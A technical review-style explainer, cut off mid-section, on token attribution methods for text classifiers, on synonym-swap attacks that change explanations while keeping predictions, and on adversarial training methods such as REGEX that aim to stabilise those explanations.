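# Adversarial Training with Embedding Noise and Token Masks for Robust Feature Explanations

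## Token attributions, adversarial training and how explanations are scored

A feature attribution explains a model's prediction by scoring each word according to how much it influenced the label. If a sentiment classifier labels the review "the plot was painfully dull" as "negative", the attribution might give 0.02 to "the", 0.10 to "plot", 0.03 to "was", 0.30 to "painfully" and 0.55 to "dull". (These numbers and those in the worked example below are invented.) People use such scores to check whether a model relied on sensible evidence, or to find that evidence quickly in a long document. But the scores are fragile. Swapping one word for a synonym can reorder them without changing the label, partly because many attribution methods depend on the slope of the model's function, which can change sharply even where the function's value hardly changes.

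Researchers have tried to make attributions more stable by changing how the classifier is trained. One method adds small worst-case noise to the numbers that represent each word. Another learns a mask that hides most of the words and trains the model to predict from the rest. Most of the text experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used classifiers about the size of BERT, a 2018 Google language model much smaller than current ones.

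### From words to scores

A text classifier first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In the review above, every word is one token. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a token embedding, a vector of typically a few hundred numbers learned in training. The rest of the computation is continuous and produces a probability for each label. An attribution traces a probability back to the input by giving each token a score. There are several ways to compute these scores.

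Attention weights are the token attributions that take the least computation. Many classifiers contain attention layers, which compute a weight for every token and pass on a weighted average of the token vectors. The explanation is the list of weights. However, *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) points out that by the last layer, the vector at one position may hold information about different tokens. A high weight on a comma therefore need not mean that the comma itself mattered.

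Input times gradient starts from the gradient, which measures how fast the output $f$ would change if one input number changed slightly, and multiplies it by that number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, write it as

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For text, $x_i$ is one coordinate of an embedding, so each token gets a vector of products. Edin and colleagues reduce this vector to a single score by taking its length (the square root of the sum of squares).

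A gradient is a local quantity, and that can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore 0, and input times gradient gives $x$ no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, to the actual input $x$:

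$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

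The baseline must be chosen, however. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros. No word has that embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero reasonably represents the absence of meaningful input. A two-variable example in Sarpong and Commey shows how much the baseline can matter. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each variable half the credit, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to $x_2$. Neither result is an error, because each compares the point with a different baseline. The path can also be chosen. *Robust Attribution Regularization*, a 2019 paper on training for steadier attributions, defines the integral along any curve and extends it to a network's intermediate layers.

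DeepLift also needs a baseline. It compares each neuron's activation on the input with its activation on the baseline and passes the differences back, layer by layer, to the tokens. Its scores likewise sum to the change in output, and computing them takes only one backward pass.

LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It hides random sets of tokens, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which tokens were present. The regression weights are the tokens' scores. LIME is slow because it runs the model many times. Edin and colleagues needed around 45 minutes on a data-centre GPU to explain a single hospital record this way. This slowness helps explain why gradient-based methods are so common in work on long texts.

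### Training against the worst small change

Ordinary training looks for model weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L$, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, small on average. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after somebody has altered each input in the most damaging way available. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its usual form:

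$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\delta$ is the change to the input, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that shift no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. The older shortcut takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps:

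$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Each round computes the gradient of the loss at the current altered input, moves every coordinate by $\alpha$ in whichever direction increases the loss, and then applies $\Pi$, which pulls the result back inside the allowed set if it has strayed outside. (The name is slightly odd, since the procedure climbs the loss. It is descent on the loss with its sign reversed.)

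Projected gradient descent was not guaranteed to find anything close to the worst case. The evidence that it does is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network trained to withstand projected gradient descent would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were more than 89% accurate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 46% accurate on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. Accuracy on inputs altered by an attack is called robust accuracy, and accuracy on unaltered inputs is called clean accuracy.

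Text does not fit this scheme directly. A pixel can become 1% brighter, but no word is 1% different from "dull". Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, got around the problem by leaving the words alone and altering their embeddings. If $s$ is the sequence of embeddings and $g$ the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to $s$, their noise is

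$$r_{\mathrm{adv}} = -\varepsilon\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2},$$

a single step of length $\varepsilon$ that makes the correct label less likely. They also had to rescale the embeddings to a fixed spread. Otherwise the model could have learned enormous embeddings, next to which the noise would be negligible.

The direction of the noise matters. With thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it barely affects the loss. Every adversarial variant that Miyato and colleagues tested beat every random one. On IMDB film reviews, an adversarial variant that also learned from unlabelled text cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. A gradient penalty, which adds the size of the loss's gradient to the training loss, also reduces the loss's sensitivity to noise, but without generating any.

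Miyato and colleagues offered the method only as a way to make the classifier generalise better. They disclaimed any use as a defence because the noisy embedding corresponds to no word, and an attacker who types text presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Later researchers have often hoped the method would do more than improve generalisation. Experiments must determine whether resistance to noise that no text can produce carries over to real word substitutions, for both predictions and explanations.

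### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be stable, faithful or plausible, and having one of these qualities does not guarantee the others. Stability is how little the scores change when the input changes slightly. Sarpong and Commey describe a worst-case measure of it, the largest change in the attribution over all inputs within a given distance of the original. Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model used, and plausibility is how well they match the evidence a person would point to.

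Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always gives the whole score to the first token is perfectly stable but worthless. Explanations can also be plausible without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the odd highlights would warn them of errors, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model produced its output.

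An attribution can also be faithful but implausible. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a model to classify questions by the type of answer they call for, and Integrated Gradients marked the name "charles" as a trigger for the yes/no class. No person would cite a name as a reason. If the model did rely on it, the attribution was faithful, and it was useful because it exposed a flaw that training the explanation to look sensible would have hidden.

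The relationship between stability and faithfulness is harder to settle. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind much of the field, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an attribution that changes sharply between two near-identical inputs with the same output must be unfaithful. But the assumption can fail, because a model may switch from one cue to another when a single word changes, and a faithful attribution should then change too. This is a reason to work on the model's training as well as the attribution method, since training can make such switches rarer. It is also a reason to distrust gains in stability when faithfulness has not been checked. Jacovi and Goldberg add that strict faithfulness is probably out of reach for any method, and they would prefer that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness.

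### The measures on a five-token example

Suppose somebody changes "plot" to "film" in the review. The probability of "negative" slips from 0.95 to 0.94, and the attribution changes as follows.

| Token | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| plot → film | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| was | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| painfully | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| dull | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Kendall's rank correlation compares the two orderings pair by pair. With $n$ tokens, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the measure is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Here, five tokens make ten pairs, two of which have flipped ("painfully" against "plot"/"film", and "was" against "the"), so the correlation is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

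Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored tokens that the two attributions have in common. For k = 2, the top tokens are "dull" and "painfully" in the original attribution and "dull" and "film" in the new one, so the overlap is 1/2. The two measures can disagree because Kendall's correlation penalises the trivial swap of "was" and "the" as heavily as the swap that moved "painfully" out of the top two. In a document with hundreds of tokens with near-zero scores, most pairs are trivial in this way.

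Both of these measure stability. For faithfulness, the usual pair comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets on which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label on the full input and $r$ the set of highest-scored tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

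If $r$ is "painfully dull" in the original review and the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.40 on the remaining text, "the plot was", comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. If the model gives it 0.90 on "painfully dull" alone, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A poor attribution that picked "the" and "was" might get a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.45. A good attribution therefore has high comprehensiveness and, on this definition, low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues either set the size of $r$ to the average length of the human-marked evidence in each dataset or average the measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

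Papers differ on whether a low or high sufficiency score is better. Edin and colleagues keep the convention that lower is better, but they divide each drop by the original probability, which would turn the 0.55 above into 0.58. The results table in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds sufficiency to comprehensiveness, which makes sense only if higher is better for both. With the sign reversed, the 0.05 above becomes −0.05, and a reader who assumes the wrong convention will rank the methods backwards.

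The ERASER results also show that one explanation can be more plausible than another but less faithful. On film reviews, attention weights agreed better with human-marked evidence than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, compared with 0.058 for random scores).

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both mislead, because a model may lose confidence on a fragment such as "The plot was" simply because its training data contained nothing similar. Both measures can also be gamed deliberately. *Goodhart's Law* reports a procedure designed to do this on Evidence Inference, a set of questions about clinical trials. It raised the comprehensiveness of *random* token scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of its predictive accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

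## Attacks that change a text's explanation and keep its prediction

An explanation can change completely while the output stays the same. For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because a slight change to the smaller number doesn't affect the output. At (0.99, 1.00), the output is also 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 moves all the attribution from the first feature to the second.

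The explanation still flips with Integrated Gradients. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99), the first number is always larger, so the method gives the first feature all the credit. On the line to (0.99, 1.00), it gives the second feature all the credit. Completeness does not prevent this flip, since the scores sum to the output in both cases.

What makes the flip possible is the sharp crease where the two inputs are equal. A smooth maximum rounds it off:

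$$f_T(x_1,x_2) = T \log\big(e^{x_1/T} + e^{x_2/T}\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f_T}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_1-x_2)/T}}.$$

A higher temperature $T$ makes the bend gentler. At $T = 0.1$, the same move lowers the first feature's share of the gradient from about 0.525 to 0.475. At $T = 0.01$, where the bend is much tighter, the share falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

The general rule involves the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient turns. For a smooth function and two inputs $x$ and $y$,

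$$\nabla f(y) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H\big(x + t(y-x)\big)\,(y-x)\,dt,$$

so the gradient can change by at most the distance moved times the largest curvature along the way. In the example with $T = 0.1$, the distance is 0.014 and the largest curvature is 5, which allows a change of 0.07. The actual change, (−0.05, +0.05), has almost exactly that length.

Stable predictions therefore don't guarantee stable explanations. The output of max never changes by more than the largest change in either input, but its slope changes abruptly at the crease, where its curvature is infinite. A network built from ReLU units has many such creases. Sarpong and Commey describe its prediction as piecewise linear and its attribution as piecewise constant, so a small step across a crease can make the attribution jump. BERT uses smoother units, so its gradient changes continuously, but it can still change quickly.

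### From images to sentences

Attacks on explanations began with images. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one that Ghorbani, Abid and Zou published in 2019. It made changes too small for a person to notice that kept the predicted class but altered the maps produced by simple gradients, DeepLift and Integrated Gradients. In the same year, Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem to the geometry of the network in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*.

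Nobody can alter a word imperceptibly, so attackers on text swap words for near-synonyms and hope that the reader sees no difference in meaning. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, built a prediction-preserving attack of this kind called TextExplanationFooler. (Keeping the label while changing the explanation is only one of several goals an attacker might have.) If $A(s)$ is the attribution for the original text $s$, the attack looks for a text $\tilde{s}$ that maximises

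$$\frac{1 - \mathrm{PCC}\big(A(\tilde{s}), A(s)\big)}{2} \quad \text{while the predicted label stays the same.}$$

PCC, the Pearson correlation, compares the scores themselves and not just their order. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 when they are unrelated. For the "painfully dull" review, where changing "plot" to "film" gave a Kendall correlation of 0.6, the Pearson correlation is 0.66.

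The attack may replace words but not add or delete them. Each substitute must come from a table of synonyms and be the same part of speech as the original, and the attack leaves common function words unchanged. The attacker needs to see the model's outputs and explanations but not its weights. The attack first finds the words whose removal changes the attribution most, then tries substitutes for each in turn.

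Ivankay and colleagues tested the attack on news articles, two sets of film reviews, Yelp reviews and a fake-news dataset. They attacked six kinds of model, from small convolutional and recurrent networks to BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and three attribution methods: the size of the gradient, Integrated Gradients and attention weights. In every combination they tried, the attack lowered the correlation more than random synonym swaps did. In one news item, a few replacements lowered the correlation for Integrated Gradients to −0.07, while the probability of the correct class, "World", fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. In a film review, the correlation fell to 0.18.

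No architecture was clearly more robust for the two gradient-based methods. Attention weights were more robust in transformers than in the recurrent network, although BERT's later layers were more fragile than its earlier ones. Picking the words at random and the substitutes carefully worked nearly as well as the full attack, so the choice of substitute mattered more than the choice of which word to replace.

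An attacker does not need access to the model under attack. Texts that Ivankay and colleagues altered to attack one model and attribution method also changed the explanations from other models and methods. In some cases, with about 10% of the words changed, these texts lowered the correlation by about 0.4 more than random swaps did. Lists of common replacements, compiled in advance for each dataset, also lowered the correlation on new texts. The list for film reviews replaced "good" with "decent", and the one for news replaced "said" with "avowed".

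*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar attack, developed in parallel, and tabulates average drops in Spearman's rank correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to the ranks of the scores. Sinha, Chen and colleagues set negative values to zero. The results below are for Integrated Gradients on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. "Random" means a synonym swap that met the same constraints but was not chosen for its effect on the explanation.

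| Model | Up to 10% of words replaced: attack | Up to 10%: random | 40–50% replaced: attack | 40–50%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| BERT, adversarially trained | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The BERT model in the last row had trained on texts altered to change its predictions, yet it had the least stable attributions of the three models. This suggests that making a model's predictions more robust does not necessarily make its explanations more stable. But the comparison includes no ordinary BERT, so the cause could be the architecture rather than the training. Later researchers trained models against attacks on the explanations themselves.

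### Substitutes that fit the sentence

An attentive reader would notice that many of the texts TextExplanationFooler produced had been altered. It turned "press the delete key" into "newspaper the delete key", and the start of a sports headline, "peek at the week", into "hoodwink at the zou". Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) gave two reasons in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*. The attack's objective rewarded any change in the attribution, however much the meaning changed. The attack also took its synonyms from a fixed table that ignored context, so it could replace the verb "press" with "newspaper".

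Their successor, TransformerExplanationAttack, hides a word and asks a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks, what could stand in its place. It also judges an altered text by a ratio:

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde{s}} \frac{\text{change in the attribution}}{\text{change in the text}}.$$

A high $k$ means that a barely noticeable edit changed the explanation a lot. The new attack turned "press the delete key" into "hit the delete key", which brought the correlation to −0.05 and gave a $k$ of 30. The older attack's version, which used "newspaper", left the correlation at 0.6 and gave a $k$ of 1.1.

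Across the same five datasets, the new attack raised $k$ by roughly 30–50% for most models and attribution methods when a sentence encoder measured the change in the text. The gain was 50–150% when the measure was perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability. $k$ rose both because the correlations fell further and because the sentences read better.

Fluent substitutions can still change a text's meaning, because a masked language model predicts words that fit the gap, and these need not be synonyms. In one published example, the headline "ben vs. the streak", about the Pittsburgh quarterback Ben Roethlisberger and another team's winning run, became "ben vs. the steelers", which sets him against his own team. The sentence encoder still gave the two texts a similarity of 0.97. Because $k$ divides by the change in the text, a similarity score that is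 too high makes the explanation look more fragile than it is.

### Did the explanation fail, or did the model change its mind?

In the max example, the gradient was correct at both points. The output depends only on the first number near (1.00, 0.99) and only on the second near (0.99, 1.00). Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, raise the same objection to the attacks on text, which may penalise an attribution method for faithfully reflecting a change in the model's reasoning. An unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because with two classes a model that reasoned at random would give the same label half the time.

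The attacks had called attribution methods into question, so Ju and colleagues observed the model's reasoning without using them. They trained a two-part model in which an extractor picks a fifth of the words in an SST-2 sentence and a classifier receives only those words. Any change in the chosen words is therefore a real change in what the model used. They then searched for synonym swaps that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. With up to 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of sentences had an altered version whose selection shared no words with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With up to 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

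This proves that a model can predict the same label from different evidence, but it does not show how often BERT or RoBERTa did so under the attacks described above. An extractor that must make hard choices is rather like the max function, and a fifth of a short sentence is only a few words, so the selection can change completely more easily than it might seem.

The objection does seem to apply to some of the published attacks. In one example from Sinha and colleagues, the attack changed "a sometimes tedious film" to "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stayed negative, but the model's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57, so the model can hardly have processed the two texts the same way. But RoBERTa's average confidence on SST-2 stayed at 0.98 even after four replacements, and its attributions changed about as much as DistilBERT's when the attack replaced up to 10% of the words.

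Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to meet the objection by tightening the constraint. They count two images as similar only if both the images and the model's raw scores for the predicted class are close. For each image, they trained a small generator to produce such neighbours and measured the average change in attribution. To test whether this measure reflects the attribution method rather than the model, they trained a good and a poor version of each classifier. On CIFAR10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. An older stability measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good model and fourth for the poor one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both.

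Even so, similar outputs do not guarantee similar reasoning, since the two points in the max example have identical outputs but different reasoning. Kiourti and colleagues also allowed the raw score to differ by a large margin, and they worked only with images. One of their side results is relevant to text too. Integrated Gradients and input times gradient were among the less stable methods but scored higher on a measure of faithfulness. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the second most stable and the least faithful. Choosing an attribution method for stability alone may therefore produce a worse explanation.

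The objection shifts the problem from the attribution method to the model, but the person reading the explanation still faces it. If a hospital's classifier gives the same code to two records with the same meaning, but for different reasons, the model is hard to trust even if the attribution method is accurate. Ju and colleagues recommend making the model more resistant to adversarial inputs before testing attribution methods on it, and leaving out predictions in which the model has little confidence. Their argument is a criticism of how researchers interpreted the attacks, and also a reason to change how models are trained.

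### How much of the fragility comes from the measure

Kamath and colleagues object to the measures used to compare explanations. If a high score in an image moves by one pixel, it may still fall on the same petal of a flower, but top-k overlap counts it as lost. This strictness makes random noise look like a serious attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, random noise reduced the top-k overlap of an ordinary network's Integrated Gradients to only 0.26.

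To fix this, they count a top pixel as preserved if it falls within a small window around one of the original top pixels. Allowing a distance of three pixels raised the score from 0.26 to 0.71. On two sets of small images, where the changes came from a deliberate attack, allowing a distance of one pixel raised the overlap from about 40% to over 90%. They also showed people pairs of attribution maps, and about 70% of the responses agreed better with the tolerant measure than with the strict one.

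The strict measures do exaggerate how much an explanation changes, but the tolerant measure may understate it. Widening the window can only raise the overlap. With 1,000 top pixels, 7 × 7 windows could cover up to 49,000 pixels, nearly all of a standard 224 × 224 image. The survey also favored the tolerant measure by counting any preference for the altered image's map as agreement.

The remedy does not carry over to text, where neighbouring words may have opposite effects. If the highest score in "not good" moves from "not" to "good", the explanation has changed in a way that matters. The warning about random changes still applies. In the first row of the table above, random synonym swaps alone lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.80, and choosing the swaps adversarially lowered it by only another 0.15. The gap almost disappears when similarity is measured by top-k overlap for the top half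 of the words. Sinha and colleagues report an overlap of 0.77 for the attack and 0.81 for random swaps, while two unrelated rankings would score about 0.5.

Part of the drop in the random baseline comes from words with near-zero scores changing order, which is trivial. But the random swaps replaced words with synonyms, as any writer might when rewording a text, and an explanation that changes substantially under ordinary rewording is unreliable even without an attack. The Pearson correlations in the two papers by Ivankay and colleagues are less likely to exaggerate the change, because large scores dominate them. A fall to −0.07 means that different words now carry the most weight. The fair measure of an attack is still how much more it changes the explanation than random synonym swaps do.

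### Larger language models

Few published tests from 2025 and 2026 apply such attacks to large language models. The nearest work, *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025), computed token attributions for six large language models on three tasks. It did this by adding bounded noise to one token's embedding at a time and observing how much the model's output changed. It compared attribution methods on faithfulness and on whether another model could recover the output from the highest-scored tokens. Neither measure shows whether an attribution would stay the same if the text were reworded.

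*Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, compares attributions on clean and adversarial versions of the same texts, including texts from SST-2. But it scores the network's layers rather than the tokens, to find out which layers matter for robustness, so its results cannot show whether a user would see different words highlighted.

Attacks on large language models are also harder to define. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe attribution for such models as largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different answers across runs, gradients take a lot of computation at that scale, and it is unclear whether an explanation should score tokens, phrases or whole documents. A classifier's prediction is unchanged if its label stays the same, but for a model that writes a paragraph, an attacker would first have to decide which differences between two answers count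 as a changed prediction.

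## Adversarial noise on word embeddings in the REGEX experiments

Changing how a model is trained may stabilise its explanations when a better attribution method cannot. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) proposed REGEX, a training method that combines worst-case noise on BERT's word embeddings with a gradient penalty and a mask over unimportant words. They expected a classifier that resists small changes to its input to also have more faithful explanations. But the noise acts on the model's predictions, so any effect on explanations is indirect.

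### What embedding noise penalises

Let $L(x)$ be the loss at the embeddings $x$ and $g$ its gradient there. For a small noise vector $r$,

$$L(x+r) \approx L(x) + g\cdot r.$$

Among all vectors of length at most $\varepsilon$, the one that increases this most points along the gradient, so

$$\max_{\lVert r\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+r) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2.$$

Training on the worst small noise is therefore roughly the same as ordinary training with a gradient penalty. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2018) derives the same result for other limits on the noise. If each coordinate may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Drucker and LeCun proposed a gradient penalty in 1992, before adversarial training existed, to help networks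 generalise.

For a one-layer classifier, the approximation is accurate when the noise is small but too low when it is large. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$, with $p = 0.95$ and a weight vector $w$ of length 2. The loss is 0.051, and its gradient has length $(1-p)\lVert w\rVert = 0.1$. Noise of length 0.1 raises the loss to 0.062, and the formula predicts 0.061. Noise of length 1 raises it to 0.33, but the formula predicts only 0.15. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) points out that the estimate holds only where the curvature term is negligible.

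Researchers disagree about how much protection the penalty gives. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated in their image classifiers and that the penalty helped even against attacks that take many steps. According to *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019), neither the penalty nor one-step noise protects sufficiently against such attacks. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ross and Doshi-Velez tested a squared version of the penalty on images of digits and letters. Their networks resisted attacks designed for other networks but seemed vulnerable to attacks designed for them. Ross and Doshi-Velez also argued that the penalty made gradients easier for people to interpret, which is a claim about plausibility.

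### Noise that needs no label

REGEX uses a variant called virtual adversarial training, which compares the model's output on the noisy input with its own output on the clean input. The correct label plays no part. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

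$$D(r) = \sum_k p_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+r)}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$. Without noise the two outputs are identical, so $D$ has its minimum at $r=0$ and its gradient there is zero. The first-order term vanishes, which leaves

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac12\, r^{\mathsf T} H r.$$

Since $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives, this looks like a penalty on curvature, which is what makes gradient-based explanations unstable. But $H$ contains the second derivatives of the divergence, not of the model. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the terms with the model's own second derivatives cancel, and only slopes remain:

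$$\tfrac12\, r^{\mathsf T} H r = \tfrac12\sum_k \frac{(\nabla p_k\cdot r)^2}{p_k}.$$

For the one-layer classifier this is $\tfrac12\,p(1-p)(w\cdot r)^2$, as given in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019). Small virtual adversarial noise therefore also works as a gradient penalty, but a squared one, so halving the noise cuts the penalty to a quarter.

Because the gradient is zero at $r=0$, an attack that starts there has no direction to follow. Miyato and colleagues start from a tiny random displacement and use the gradient there to turn it towards the direction in which the output is most sensitive. One such step was enough. Adversarial noise penalises sensitivity in this worst direction, rather than summed over all directions as random noise does. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 1.11% with ordinary training, 0.84% with random noise and 0.64% with virtual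 adversarial noise.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model learns a specific task. It adds up the KL divergence in both directions and limits the noise to 0.00001 per embedding coordinate. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, but only from 92.9% to 93.0% on SST. *SMART* also keeps each training update from changing the model's predictions too much, so the noise may not account for all of the improvement.

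### Why small gradients do not guarantee stable explanations

The explanation of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ flips when the larger input becomes the smaller one. Multiplying the function by 0.01 makes every gradient 100 times smaller, which would greatly reduce a gradient penalty. But the gradient still flips, from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01), and Kendall's correlation and top-k overlap show the same change as before.

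A ranking is stable only if the gaps between scores are large compared with the changes an attacker can cause. If the top score exceeds the second by $\gamma$, their order cannot change if each moves by less than $\gamma/2$. A penalty that shrinks all the scores equally also shrinks the gaps. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) therefore proposes training that widens the gaps directly, without taking curvature into account.

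A model can also reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. In the one-layer example, doubling the weights raises $p$ from 0.95 to 0.997 and cuts the length of the loss gradient from 0.1 to 0.011. The virtual adversarial penalty also falls, to about a quarter. But the score $w\cdot x$, from which the model computes its probability, becomes twice as sensitive to the input.

The third difficulty is that changes in attribution can cancel out. If noise raises one word's contribution to the loss by 0.5 and lowers another's by 0.5, the loss stays the same, and adversarial training has nothing to correct. *Robust Attribution Regularization* proves that ordinary adversarial training controls only the sum of such contributions, so it may control the individual ones only weakly. The same paper shows that in one-layer models, training for robust predictions also makes the attributions robust, but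 BERT has many layers. These arguments don't settle whether noise improves the explanations of a real text classifier, and REGEX is one of the larger attempts to find out.

### The four parts of REGEX

REGEX minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$L = L_{\text{classify}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{gradient}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{noise}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{explanation}}.$$

$L_{\text{classify}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the label.

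$L_{\text{gradient}}$ is the L2 norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the embeddings, plus the L2 norm of all the model's weights. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, in ReLU networks, smaller weights reduce the largest possible change in an explanation. If $L_{\text{gradient}}$ helps, the reason may therefore be the penalty on the weights rather than the penalty on the gradient.

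$L_{\text{noise}}$ is the virtual adversarial loss. It uses SMART's noise settings and two attack steps. BERT represents each token with 768 numbers, and REGEX inputs have at most 256 tokens, so if no number changes by more than 0.00001, the whole noise vector is tiny, with a length of at most 0.0044. Since the penalty grows with the square of the noise, we might expect the penalty to have almost no effect.

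$L_{\text{explanation}}$ uses the model's own attributions as a training signal. For each training text, REGEX computes Integrated Gradients for the correct label, masks the 15% of tokens with the lowest scores, and runs the model on the masked text. The loss is the KL divergence between the attention weights from the first position to each other token and the Integrated Gradients scores, summed over the full and masked texts. It doesn't compare the model's predictions on the two texts, although Li and colleagues wanted the model to give similar outputs with and without the unimportant words.

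Training took 2.1 times as long as usual. Prediction took no longer, since all four losses apply only during training.

### Faithfulness on six review datasets

Li and colleagues trained a BERT model on each of six review datasets: SST, IMDB, Yelp, and Amazon reviews of digital music (AmazDigiMu), pantry goods (AmazPantry) and musical instruments (AmazInstr). They tested each model on its own dataset and on two others, and compared it with a BERT trained on the classification loss alone. They used five attribution methods: attention weights, scaled attention (each weight multiplied by its gradient), input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, with random scores as a control.

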